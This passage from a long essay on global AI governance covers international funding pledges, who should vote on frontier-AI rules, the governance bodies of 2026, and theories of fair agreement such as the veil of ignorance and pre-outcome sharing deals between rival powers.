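| Proposed UN Global Fund for AI, 2026 | $3 billion | Target |

Most of these figures are amounts announced rather than paid. The bank's figure records approved financing, which buyers normally have to repay, and the Kenyan project is a commercial investment. The United States closed its main aid agency, USAID, in 2025, so the American pledges from 2023 and 2024 may not have been paid in full.

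Even if governments paid the full $3 billion, the money would not buy much independence. At $30,000 per H100, it would pay for 100,000 chips, less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2, with nothing left for buildings or staff. The money could do more if it were spent on training people and on testing and adapting existing models. According to a brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI, as described by allAfrica, models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles.

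### Do markets already do this?

Benefit sharing may be unnecessary if AI spreads quickly on its own. By January 2025 the main American chatbots were available in most countries, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's open-weight Llama 2, and the price of using a model was falling fast. Companies want new customers, and most people can benefit from AI without building their own. Diverting scarce chips from leading developers could also delay inventions that would help poor countries, although a $3 billion fund is too small to cause much delay.

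Prices still matter for heavy use. Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate monthly use of a leading model through a developer's paid interface cost about $18. That was 9 percent of monthly output per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. At a tenth of that price, the Ethiopian figure would drop below 2 percent, but people without electricity or an internet connection still wouldn't benefit.

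Sharing services that will soon be cheap mainly helps people get them sooner. If computing costs halve in a year, the clinics in the earlier example will be able to pay for consultations themselves, so a $100 million subsidy would bring 100 million consultations forward by one year. That may be an excellent use of the money, since a patient with untreated tuberculosis may not survive the wait. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Barbados summit that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the global South. He has a commercial interest in this, but his remark also suggests that at least one major seller thinks the market is moving too slowly.

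Markets do much less to spread control of AI than to spread its use. A company gains a customer when a clinic uses its model, but may lose one when the health ministry learns to run its own, so it has little reason to pay for training the ministry's staff. Open-weight models are a partial exception, because their developers give away what others would charge for. But those developers can keep their next model private, and the ministry has no say in that.

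## Who should have a say in the rules?

A claim to the technology's benefits doesn't by itself give the ministry a say in whether its supplier keeps the next model private. Similarly, a tenant is entitled to a warm flat but usually has no vote on which boiler the landlord buys, while a part-owner of the building has a vote even if she lives elsewhere.

Companies that talk about "democratising AI" often blur different aims. *Democratising AI* (Elizabeth Seger, Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) separates four meanings: letting more people use AI, letting more people build it, spreading its profits, and giving more people control over decisions about it. These aims can conflict. For example, if the public had control over AI and voted to keep a dangerous model private, fewer people could use it or build on it.

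### Dividing a hundred votes

Suppose states are negotiating a treaty that would require outside testers to approve every frontier model before release. The parties are a leading state with 340 million people, an island state with 300,000, and a firm in the leading state with 5,000 employees. People usually claim a say in a decision because they are affected by it, are subject to it, bear its risks, or have the competence or capacity to carry it out. The table shows one way to divide 100 votes on each of these grounds, and includes the UN General Assembly's rule of one vote per state for comparison.

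| Ground | Leading state | Island state | Firm | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being affected | 99.9 | 0.1 | 0 | One vote per person; the firm's staff vote as citizens |
| Being subject to the rule | 50 | 0 | 50 | The treaty binds only the government that enforces the test and the firm that takes it |
| Bearing the risk | 99.1 | 0.9 | 0 | Each islander stands to lose ten times as much as a citizen of the leading state |
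| Capacity to act | 50 | 0 | 50 | The test needs the cooperation of both the government and the firm |
| Equality of states | 50 | 50 | 0 | One vote per state |

The idea that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is popular but hard to apply. Robert Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that who is affected depends on what the voters decide, so nobody can draw up the list of voters beforehand. He concluded that the list should include anyone whom any possible decision might affect, which often means everyone in the world. That conclusion is more plausible for decisions about frontier AI than for most others.

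Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power in proportion to their stakes in a decision. A small island with one port and one hospital network has no backup if an AI agent breaks into either, so its people may have more at stake than Americans do. Even if each islander had ten times as much at stake as each American, the island would get less than one vote in a hundred because it has so few people. Someone would also have to measure the stakes, and each party has a reason to exaggerate its own.

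Both grounds give latecomers a much stronger claim as a group, because almost four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. They don't support giving an island of 300,000 as many votes as India. Equal votes rest on the sovereign equality of states, a principle of the UN Charter that is hard to defend as democratic. A small island may do better to ask for protections that no majority can remove.

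If only those subject to a rule get a say in it, the islanders get none when the treaty binds only developers and their governments. If the treaty also forbids anyone to run an untested model, the islanders have to obey it too, and equal shares would give each party a third of the votes. Rules that keep foreigners out are a harder case. Arash Abizadeh argued in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) that a state that uses force to control its border has to justify its border rules to the foreigners it excludes. David Miller replied that stopping people from doing one thing is not coercion if they still have decent alternatives. Refusing to sell chips to another country resembles Miller's case. But American export rules also cover some chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they restrict what one foreign company may sell to another.

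The firm's best argument for setting the rules is that its engineers understand the models better than any diplomat. The philosopher David Estlund replied to experts who claim authority, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" An engineer may know the chance that a model will cause an accident, but that doesn't tell her how much danger islanders should accept for a product that mostly benefits other people.

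The capacity to carry out a rule is a more practical basis for giving people a say, because the rule fails if they refuse to carry it out. The International Monetary Fund weights votes largely by economic size, and the United States has about 16.5 percent, enough to block the biggest decisions, which need 85 percent. At the International Labour Organization, employers vote too, since each country sends two delegates for its government, one for employers and one for workers. But giving the firm half the votes on its own safety test would be far too much. The island gets no votes on this basis, but if the firm could escape the test by moving its servers there, the treaty would need the island's cooperation as well.

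The grounds for having a say conflict less if different people settle different questions. Testers can estimate how dangerous a model is, and governments can judge whether they could enforce a rule. Everyone exposed to the danger should decide how much of it is acceptable. This division gives the firm no vote on that last question, but it doesn't settle how many votes each country should have.

### Obedience without a vote

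Legitimacy is the right of an institution to make rules, as distinct from its power to enforce them. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, who later helped design the proposed licensing institute, looked for a standard that asks for less than full justice but more than mutual convenience. States that waited for a perfectly just institution would never cooperate. On their standard, an international institution is legitimate if it meets these conditions:

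- democratic states continue to consent to it;
- it does not persistently violate basic human rights;
- it provides benefits that people would otherwise lack, and no practical alternative would do much better;
- it roughly follows its own procedures and pursues the goals it announces;
- outsiders can get the information they need to check its conduct, and can challenge its goals and press it to change.

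Buchanan and Keohane thought that the consent of states was not enough, because many governments don't represent their people and weak states often have little choice. They also thought it unrealistic to require worldwide democracy, since the world lacks the political institutions that make elections work within a country.

The condition about information rules out more than it seems to. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) describes how cybersecurity worries led the Trump administration to provide for government scrutiny of frontier models before release. Participation is voluntary and the benchmarking process is classified. This may be good national policy, but if it became the world's safety test, other countries could not check whether it was strict or whether it favoured American firms.

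Buchanan and Keohane's standard still offers the island less than it might hope for, because it gives outsiders something closer to a right to an answer than a right to decide. A testing body run by five democracies could meet the standard if it published its methods and answered complaints, even if the island never had a vote.

In the posthumous collection *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that politics first has to provide order and safety, and that rulers who do so by terrorising people recreate the danger they were meant to remove. A state must therefore offer a justification of its power to each person over whom it claims authority, a requirement he called the Basic Legitimation Demand. The Spartans offered no justification to the Helots, whom they held in servitude, and Williams thought that relationship was closer to war than to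 politics.

People's acceptance of a justification for power does not count if that power produced the acceptance. For example, if a country depends on one AI supplier and its health ministry endorses the supplier's rules because it fears losing the service, the endorsement does nothing to justify those rules.

Williams was writing about states, and a firm can reply that it claims no authority and only sells a product. That reply is fair when customers have other suppliers. A treaty body that forbids Barbadians to run an untested model cannot make the same reply, because it plainly claims authority over them. It would owe them an explanation they could accept, but not necessarily a vote. Williams thought that what people can accept depends on time and place, and that in modern societies an acceptable explanation has to be broadly liberal. People who elect their own government may well reject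 rules they cannot change, but this is a claim about their attitudes and could be false.

Recent writers on AI have asked for more than this. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), Eva Erman and Markus Furendal objected that people tend to judge AI governance by its results and neglect how decisions are made. They argued that legitimacy requires a minimum of democracy and concluded that much of the global governance of AI falls short. Okolo and Raji added that economic and political power reinforce each other here, because states and companies with more resources have more influence over the rules, and those rules then help them keep their lead.

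In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried to give the public a direct say in a chatbot's rules. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles, and researchers trained a model on the results. It performed about as well as a model trained on the company's own principles and showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories. Anthropic later adopted one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, for its commercial models. The experiment shows that a company can turn public votes into training instructions. However, nobody outside the United States took part, participants voted only on how the model should behave and not on whether to build it, and the company chose which results to use.

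### The case for a small table

Many diplomats would object that the more states have a vote, the less they decide. Moisés Naím's *Minilateralism* (2009) proposed inviting the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on a problem. Only 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol at first, and almost every other state joined later. For frontier AI, the smallest number might be two, the United States and China. A deal between them that prevented a serious accident would protect people in small island states more than a universal treaty that came ten years later.

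The talks on autonomous weapons are the usual example of what goes wrong otherwise. Parties to a UN weapons convention took up the subject in 2014, and a group of government experts has met every year since 2017. Chesterman calls progress halting at best and says it has been held up by disputes over how to define autonomous weapons and human control. According to The Science Diplomat, governments did not agree to start developing rules until November 2026, and they left open whether the rules will be binding.

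But Chesterman also observes that states more able to deploy such weapons tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments. If so, the number of states was not the main obstacle, and a smaller meeting of the most capable ones might have agreed on less. The argument for small groups works when the capable states want a rule and others slow them down, but not when the capable states themselves object, as the United States does to international oversight of AI.

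Small groups also write rules that others have to follow. In 1989 the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force to combat money laundering. It now has about 40 members and publishes a "grey list" of countries whose controls it finds weak. Barbados, which is not a member, was on the list from 2020 to 2024. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF working paper that being listed reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. The task force can act quickly, as Naím would want, and its rules probably stop some crime. But countries that can lose this much have a strong claim to help write the rules.

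Chesterman thinks the strongest argument for including more states may be that AI rules will have to be global to work, since bad actors can move or hide. Because this argument is about effectiveness, it gives most weight to countries where a developer might move and little to a poor country with no data centres, whatever risks its people bear.

### The bodies of 2026

Until recently, most countries had no part in the main agreements on AI. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven members of the G7 belonged to all seven of the main initiatives, and that a hundred other states belonged to none. Two UN bodies, a Chinese-led organisation and a Nordic appeal have since offered them ways to take part.

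| Body | Who belongs | How it decides | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | The General Assembly appoints them from the Secretary-General's list | Publish assessments that do not prescribe policy |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Every UN member, with companies and others taking part | Discussion, which the co-chairs summarise | Share information and suggest common ground |
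| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding states | No voting rules in China's public summary | Cooperation and training, once it is running |
| Finnish and Norwegian appeal | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission at its launch | Leaders sign or don't | Ask companies and governments to act |

The General Assembly set up both UN bodies by consensus in August 2025. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a draft from the month before, limited them to non-military AI, which excluded the uses that frighten states most. No more than two of the panel's 40 experts may share a nationality or an employer, which stops the leading states from filling it. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel reports on the evidence without telling governments what to do, which fits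 the idea of leaving estimates of danger to experts.

The United Nations' website for its *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* says that "for the first time, every country has a seat at the table of AI". More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states and many organisations attended the forum's first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it, and the next session is in New York in May 2027. Countries differed over basic aims. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law, while the joint statement of the G77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. *Dialogue as Governance* found much more agreement on access to AI and the capacity to govern it, and suggests that this theme could produce actual commitments.

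China's organisation is the only one of the four based on a treaty. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that promotes cooperation and governance so that AI develops beneficially, safely and fairly. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that the countries that signed on 16 July included Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian states. CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) lists eight more that signed in late July, including Dominica, a Caribbean island state of about 70,000 people.

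*外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reports that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation had 38 founding members by November, when China became the first to ratify the agreement. China's foreign ministry promised practical cooperation and training for the global South. Dominica may gain more from that help than from a vote on frontier models. But until the voting rules are public, outsiders can't tell whether China, as founder and host, will control the organisation. Buchanan and Keohane would also give little weight to the consent of its undemocratic members, though they would count Brazil's.

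The Finnish and Norwegian appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies for mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards, report serious incidents to each other and give every region access to scientific expertise. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. It doesn't say who would vote in that institution.

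Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan signed the appeal for global oversight of AI alongside Germany, Canada and Australia. Within four days the number of countries had grown to 26, without the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). In *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, Eriksen (2026) quotes a Norwegian professor, Morten Goodwin, who said the appeal had no real power. He is right, and the same is true of most appeals, but this one calls for an institution that would have some power.

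The camps overlap despite their sponsors' rivalry. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan signed the Nordic appeal in September. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he had praised China's leadership in July and predicted that the Shanghai body could become a leading institution for AI. A weaker state has good reason to join both, since membership has few drawbacks and each sponsor then has to compete for its support.

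### What a seat is worth

Several developing countries used the UN meetings in September to ask for more than representation in AI governance. DR Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that poorer countries should do more than use technology that others have designed, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). She objected to these countries receiving standards they had not properly helped to write, which is an argument that those subject to rules should have a say in them. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the General Assembly's debate, asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who answers for the harm. The last question matters because a developer that is not accountable to anyone abroad can ignore the other three.

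Barbados's demand for a kill switch is narrower. The switch would give its government the final say over whether a foreign model keeps running in its territory, but no role in writing common rules.

DR Congo holds one of the Security Council's ten elected seats until the end of 2027, so it already has a vote in a body with real powers. But the United States and China can veto any resolution that would bind them. No country has a veto at the Global Dialogue, but its conclusions are not binding.

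Chesterman's essay explains why even a much stronger UN body might disappoint. It reviews *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, and criticizes Maas for repeatedly saying what "we" should do without explaining who has the power and the motive to do it. Private firms decide what to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it. In the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, states committed to bringing their digital technology laws into line with human rights, but only "called on" technology companies to respect those rights.

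Even if every country at the next session of the Dialogue endorsed testing before release, developers would have no new legal duty until a government with authority over them, or over a market they need, passed a law. Chesterman accepts that states still have such powers, and American chip controls are his main example. A seat in a body without such powers therefore matters only as far as it influences the few governments that can act, and on AI rules that influence has so far been small.

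Weak agreements with broad membership can grow stronger. Chesterman notes that human rights law began with commitments that many states accepted and that demanded little of them. The Universal Declaration of 1948 was not binding, but it led to two binding covenants in 1966, which took effect ten years later. Countries without much power helped write all three texts. But frontier models change within months, so a forum that needs 28 years to produce binding law can do little about a model due for release next spring. It may still help settle who gets access to AI and on what terms, because those questions will remain open for decades.

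Attending also has drawbacks. A small island's UN mission may have fewer than ten diplomats, and sending them to Geneva or Shanghai leaves less time for fishing rights or climate finance. Their presence also lets stronger states describe the result as inclusive. This is more a reason to publish objections than to stay away, because an absent state can't put its objections on the record.

Countries have more control over what happens within their own borders. About 13 African states had AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025, and Okolo and Raji describe bills before the parliaments of Nigeria and Kenya, though they find that the Nigerian bill has few technical requirements. Barbados could likewise write its kill switch into its own contracts, if the supplier still agreed to sell, but the switch would work only on a model that had already reached Barbados. Barbados would need the American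 government's cooperation to delay a release in California, and that government voted against even a panel of scientists.

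## Can parties agree without agreeing about justice?

Barbados and the United States do not need a shared theory of justice to agree on a treaty. People with opposed principles often accept the same rule, sometimes for different reasons. Philosophers and social scientists have suggested several ways to find such rules without settling the deeper dispute.

### Agreeing on the worst

In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) observed that people who can't agree on what is fair usually find it easy to agree on what is grossly unfair. One of their examples is a peasant who has to sell his child into bondage to buy aspirin for his sick wife. They thought such cases were easy because one party's interests count for almost nothing, whereas philosophers usually look for the best balance of interests. Buchanan, Cole and Keohane also relied on gross unfairness being easier to agree on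 than fairness when they started from extreme deprivation.

The home country's options for the medical AI include going without it and giving it to everyone free, after which the firm stops improving it. Three groups had health scores of 10, 20 and 30 under the first option and 13, 22 and 31 under the second. The second has a larger total, a smaller gap between top and bottom, and a higher score for the worst-off. People who hold any of these three standards can therefore agree to reject going without the system, although each standard leads to a different choice among the remaining options.

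This kind of agreement excludes very little. It also doesn't settle who should pay, since people can agree that nobody should die of untreated tuberculosis and still disagree about whether the firm, its government or the patient's government owes the treatment. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's historical examples, which include "gifts" of smallpox-infested blankets to American Indians, probably make agreement look easier than it is. Nearly everyone condemns those acts today, when doing so requires no sacrifice, but some powerful people at the time did not.

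### Arrows from many starting points

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, looked for policy changes that people with different values could all support. They assumed, without arguing for it, that this century will bring superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in general. They asked how this should change people's priorities, whatever they are now.

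Bostrom and colleagues look for a fairly simple function that converts the weight someone gives to economic equality today into the weight they should give it in the special circumstances that superintelligence would create. If the function adds the same amount to every starting weight, a socialist and a libertarian should both give equality more weight, though they will still disagree about how much of it they want. The name "vector field" comes from mathematics, where it means a map with an arrow at every point, like a wind chart.

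The method is useful only if the arrows form a pattern. If every ideology had its own reaction to superintelligence, *f* would just be a lookup table. Bostrom and colleagues also exclude patterns that nobody would want everyone to follow. For instance, AI might give each of two rivals a stronger reason to attack the other, but neither would recommend that both attack more.

Their points about allocation start with risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would be exposed to any catastrophe it caused. Anyone who cares about fairness should therefore want her to get a share of the benefits if things go well. She couldn't rely on compensation afterwards, because a catastrophe might kill her or leave nobody able to pay.

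Abundance would also make generosity much cheaper. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 percent of its output would give everyone alive $40,000 a year. A single rich state could also give much more with a small share of its output. The United States produces roughly $30 trillion a year, and 0.1 percent of that is about $43 for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. If its economy grew a hundredfold, the same share would be about $4,300 each, roughly four times the income at the $3-a-day poverty line.

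This argument works only if a government already has at least a little concern for foreigners. Bostrom and colleagues accept this, and conclude that ensuring some generosity matters more than raising the average. They call the aim "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity. One way to achieve it is to give many actors with different values some influence over the future.

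Bostrom and colleagues also favour continuity, because AI could concentrate wealth and power in fewer hands or abruptly change who holds them. Zambia has as much reason as anyone to fear concentration, but it might welcome a change in who holds wealth and power. In a footnote, Bostrom and colleagues concede that if everyone swapped places at random, those who are badly off now would gain on average, at the expense of present elites. A latecomer could reasonably read "continuity" as a request to respect the leader's position.

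A comment on *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a blog post summarising the paper, raises the more general doubt that the same facts may affect two people's views in almost unrelated ways if one cares about material consumption and the other about dignity and relationships. This doubt is weaker for safety and extreme poverty, which affect nearly everything people value, than for questions such as who should control a model.

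### What would people choose behind the veil?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance know general facts about economics and psychology but nothing about their own talents, wealth, beliefs or place in history. Rawls thought they would choose the difference principle, partly because they would reason by maximin, which means picking the option whose worst outcome is best. They would reason this way because they have no basis for estimating their chances, they can't choose again, and the worst positions under other principles might be intolerable.

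The economist John Harsanyi had proposed a similar device in the 1950s, but he thought that people behind the veil should assume an equal chance of being anyone, and so should choose the rule with the highest average utility, or wellbeing. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, he argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Suppose you have a dull job in New York and could fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The plane might crash, so under maximin you should stay. Rawls replied that he never meant maximin as a rule for everyday risks.

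Selling the medical AI system to whoever can pay gives scores of 11, 26 and 50, an average of 29. Selling it but supplying public clinics free gives 16, 25 and 40, an average of 27. If the scores measure wellbeing directly, Harsanyi's rule selects the first option and Rawls's the second. But if the scores measure health, and each doubling of health adds the same amount to wellbeing, the second option also has the higher average wellbeing, so both rules select it.

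The dispute has lasted half a century. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that people would reject Rawls's principle even if they could not assign probabilities. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, thinks Rawls was modelling the moral ideals of reciprocity and autonomy, while Harsanyi was modelling impersonal concern. If Moehler is right, people have to settle part of the moral argument before they can design the veil, so the veil can't be a neutral way to end that argument.

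### Students, incomes and trees

Frohlich and Oppenheimer thought philosophers were poorly placed to guess what a varied group would choose, so they asked groups of students in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. Five students at a time studied four principles:

- make the lowest income as high as possible;
- make the average income as high as possible;
- make the average as high as possible above a guaranteed floor;
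- make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between richest and poorest.

The students had to pass a test on the principles. In the basic version, they then practised by choosing between income distributions. Each student drew an income class at random and received $1 for every $10,000 of income in that class. Finally, each group discussed the principles and voted by secret ballot. The group's choice determined which distributions its pay could come from, but a random draw decided who got which income. If the group failed to agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

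Of the 83 groups that needed unanimity, 76 reached it. All seven failures were in Warsaw, where the experimenters ended the session at the first impasse. Among the 81 groups that chose a principle, including some that voted by majority, only one chose Rawls's principle of the highest floor and ten chose the highest average. About three-quarters chose the highest average with a guaranteed floor. In their discussions, students said they didn't want anyone to starve but also wanted to reward work.

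The students agreed less about how high the floor should be. The average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year at the three North American universities, and $19,700 in Warsaw. States could similarly agree that every country should have a minimum of computing power and then argue for years about how many chips that means. The students also played for small sums and knew their own circumstances outside the laboratory, although the result held when the experimenters raised the stakes or removed every mention of justice.

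Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, applied the idea to an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 people online, most of them living in Britain, to play a tree-harvesting game. Each participant had one of four fields, some with many trees and some with few, and believed that three other people had the rest, though those players were computer programs. Each participant chose whether the AI should help the players with the worst fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and others did not.

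| Study | Participants | What was different | Effect of the veil on the odds of helping the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 times higher |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 times higher |
| 3 | 891 | Participants played the game live | 2.2 times higher |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were programs | 4.5 times higher |
| 5 | 235 | The rules had only the labels "A" and "B" | No reliable effect |

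For example, odds 2.6 times higher would raise support from 50 percent to 72 percent. Weidinger and colleagues then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off would now have done better under the other rule. Among them, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their field. This suggests that agreements people make behind a veil may last longer, but the second choice was hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by keeping to their first.

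Weidinger and colleagues think the veil works mainly by making people consider fairness. In the first study, whether participants behind the veil mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51 percent of the variation in those choices, while their attitude to risk accounted for under 7 percent. But they gave those explanations after choosing, and may have made their motives sound better than they were. The fourth study also fits this account poorly, because its participants favoured the worst-off when there was nobody to be fair to. The fifth suggests that the wording mattered, since "most disadvantaged" hints at what a decent person would do.

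The two sets of experiments seem to conflict, because most of Weidinger's participants behind the veil gave priority to the worst-off and almost none of the earlier groups did. The different choices on offer probably explain much of this. Weidinger and colleagues offered only two rules, neither of which was the floor that the students had preferred. Their AI also gave away extra trees, whereas some of the students expected redistribution to come out of what people had earned.

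It matters whether people behind a veil of ignorance want fairness or insurance, because they no longer need insurance once they know their position. Bjerk's *In front of and behind the veil of ignorance* (2016) found that people's views on redistribution became more extreme as they grew surer of their income, and concluded that most of them had wanted insurance. *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) found instead that people's preferences about equality were independent of their attitudes to risk. Some people probably want fairness and others insurance.

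Removing self-interest can also reveal moral disagreement. UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile* describes an experiment in which some participants had to state their moral views behind a veil of ignorance. This made their behaviour less selfish but drove their judgements of fairness further apart, because they held different ideals. A veil may therefore correct the self-serving bias of American and Chinese negotiators but leave them with an honest disagreement about equality and efficiency.

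### Signing before anyone knows who will win

Nobody knows for certain who will lead in AI in ten years, and that uncertainty could partly substitute for the veil of ignorance, even though no procedure can make the American government forget that it leads now. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that rival powers should consider agreeing to share future resources while they are still unsure who would otherwise take nearly everything. Like house insurance, such a deal has to be made before the outcome is known.

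Suppose two states compete for a prize of 100 that goes entirely to the winner, and each values an amount *x* at its square root, so the first few units matter more than the last few. If each has an even chance of winning, competing is worth half of √100, or 5, to each state. An equal split is worth √50, or about 7.07, so both should accept it.

If the odds are 80 to 20, the gamble is worth 8 to the favourite, which will demand at least 64 because √64 is 8. The gamble is worth 2 to the underdog, which would accept as little as 4. Both can still gain from a deal, but the favourite would now reject an equal split.

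| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite accepts | Least the underdog accepts | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 70% | 49 | 9 | 42 |
| 80% | 64 | 4 | 32 |
| 95% | 90.25 | 0.25 | 9.5 |

The gain from a deal also tends to shrink with time. If the odds are even today and equally likely to be 80 to 20 for either side next year, waiting cuts the gain from 50 to 32. News sometimes moves the odds closer to even, but Forethought shows that the gain falls on average.

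The favourite may still hold out. In Forethought's example, the winner gets 10,000 units, the loser gets 1, and both sides care about the order of magnitude of what they have. If they always share the gain equally, the favourite expects better terms later. The underdog can offer it a larger share to sign now, which leaves both better off. With the square-root figures, the favourite has no such reason to wait. An equal division of the gain gives it 80 today. If its chance of winning is equally likely to be 95 or 65 percent by next year, waiting gives it 95 or 65, which averages 80 but adds risk.

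All of this assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If each thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, each demands 64, and the two demands total 128, which is more than the prize of 100. With these preferences, a deal becomes impossible once each side puts its own chance above about 71 percent. The lawsuit experiments give some reason to expect such mutual overconfidence.

The argument also depends on how much each side dislikes risk. If each side valued every extra unit as much as the last, the favourite would demand 80 and the underdog 20, so neither would gain from a deal. Bostrom and colleagues argue that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten lives. That seems right, but those who rise to lead great powers may be less cautious, and a leader who cares mainly about coming first would get little from half the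 prize.

Even a deal that both sides wanted would need to be enforced against whoever won, and it could be unfair to everyone else. Forethought's general case for voluntary deals is that the parties gain and nobody else is hurt, but if two powers divide the whole prize between them, nothing is left for Zambia. Forethought replies that two centres of power would still be better than one, which is probably true, though it is a low standard. The deal would need a separate clause to provide for the girl in Azerbaijan.

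### The case for waiting

People who sign an agreement early know less than they will later. Forethought compares them to children, who are barred from taking on debt or signing long employment contracts because they may not understand what they are giving up. A government might sell its claim to a future technology that it can't yet imagine using, or insist on a moral principle that it later rejects. If AI has replaced most paid work by then, the country's citizens may have no way to earn back what their government gave away.

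Early terms can also favour people who already understand what is being offered. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of state-owned wealth. Inflation was destroying people's savings and few of them knew anything about shares, so most sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. An indebted government could likewise sell a share in future AI profits too early and for too little.

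Forethought suggests several safeguards. A cap could stop anyone from committing more than, say, 10 percent of their future claims. Courts or agreed arbitrators could cancel deals that were clearly unwise when they were made, but not those that merely turned out badly. A treaty could expire or include a provision for review, like the one in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which applied after thirty years. But renewal talks would reflect the balance of power at the time, and each side may race to be ahead when they begin. A permanent floor with a review of everything above it would probably avoid the worst of both problems, because a mistake about the floor does less harm than a mistake about the whole division.

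### When the balance of power changes

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls distinguished two kinds of settlement between people with different moral views. A modus vivendi is a settlement that each side keeps only because it suits the present balance of power. His example was sixteenth-century Europe, where Catholics and Protestants sometimes tolerated each other, but either side would have imposed its faith if it had become strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, each side supports the same principles for moral reasons drawn from its own view, so it would keep to them even if it became dominant.

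An agreement between two rivals to split the prize starts as a modus vivendi, since each signs only because it might lose. A guaranteed minimum of health care has a better chance of becoming an overlapping consensus, because a utilitarian, a Catholic and a human rights lawyer can all support it from their own convictions, which don't depend on who leads in AI. Support in principle can still give way under pressure. Many rich countries endorsed fair access to COVID-19 vaccines while buying most of the early supply.

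Rawls thought a modus vivendi could slowly turn into a consensus as people came to value the institutions it created. He was writing about citizens who grow up under the same constitution. States share something weaker at best, and AI may change the balance of power between them before they come to value it.

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe doubts that any consensus is as inclusive as this suggests. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, she argues that acts of power help create every social order, which therefore bears traces of what it excluded, and that calling the result a consensus hides who lost. In Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, she still accepts that a democracy needs some consensus on its basic values and institutions, but wants citizens to have real alternatives to choose between and to treat each other as legitimate opponents.

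The seabed agreement of 1994 fits her description. Most industrial countries then joined, so diplomats could fairly call it a success. But the list of members does not show that the agreement also removed the duty to transfer technology to developing countries.

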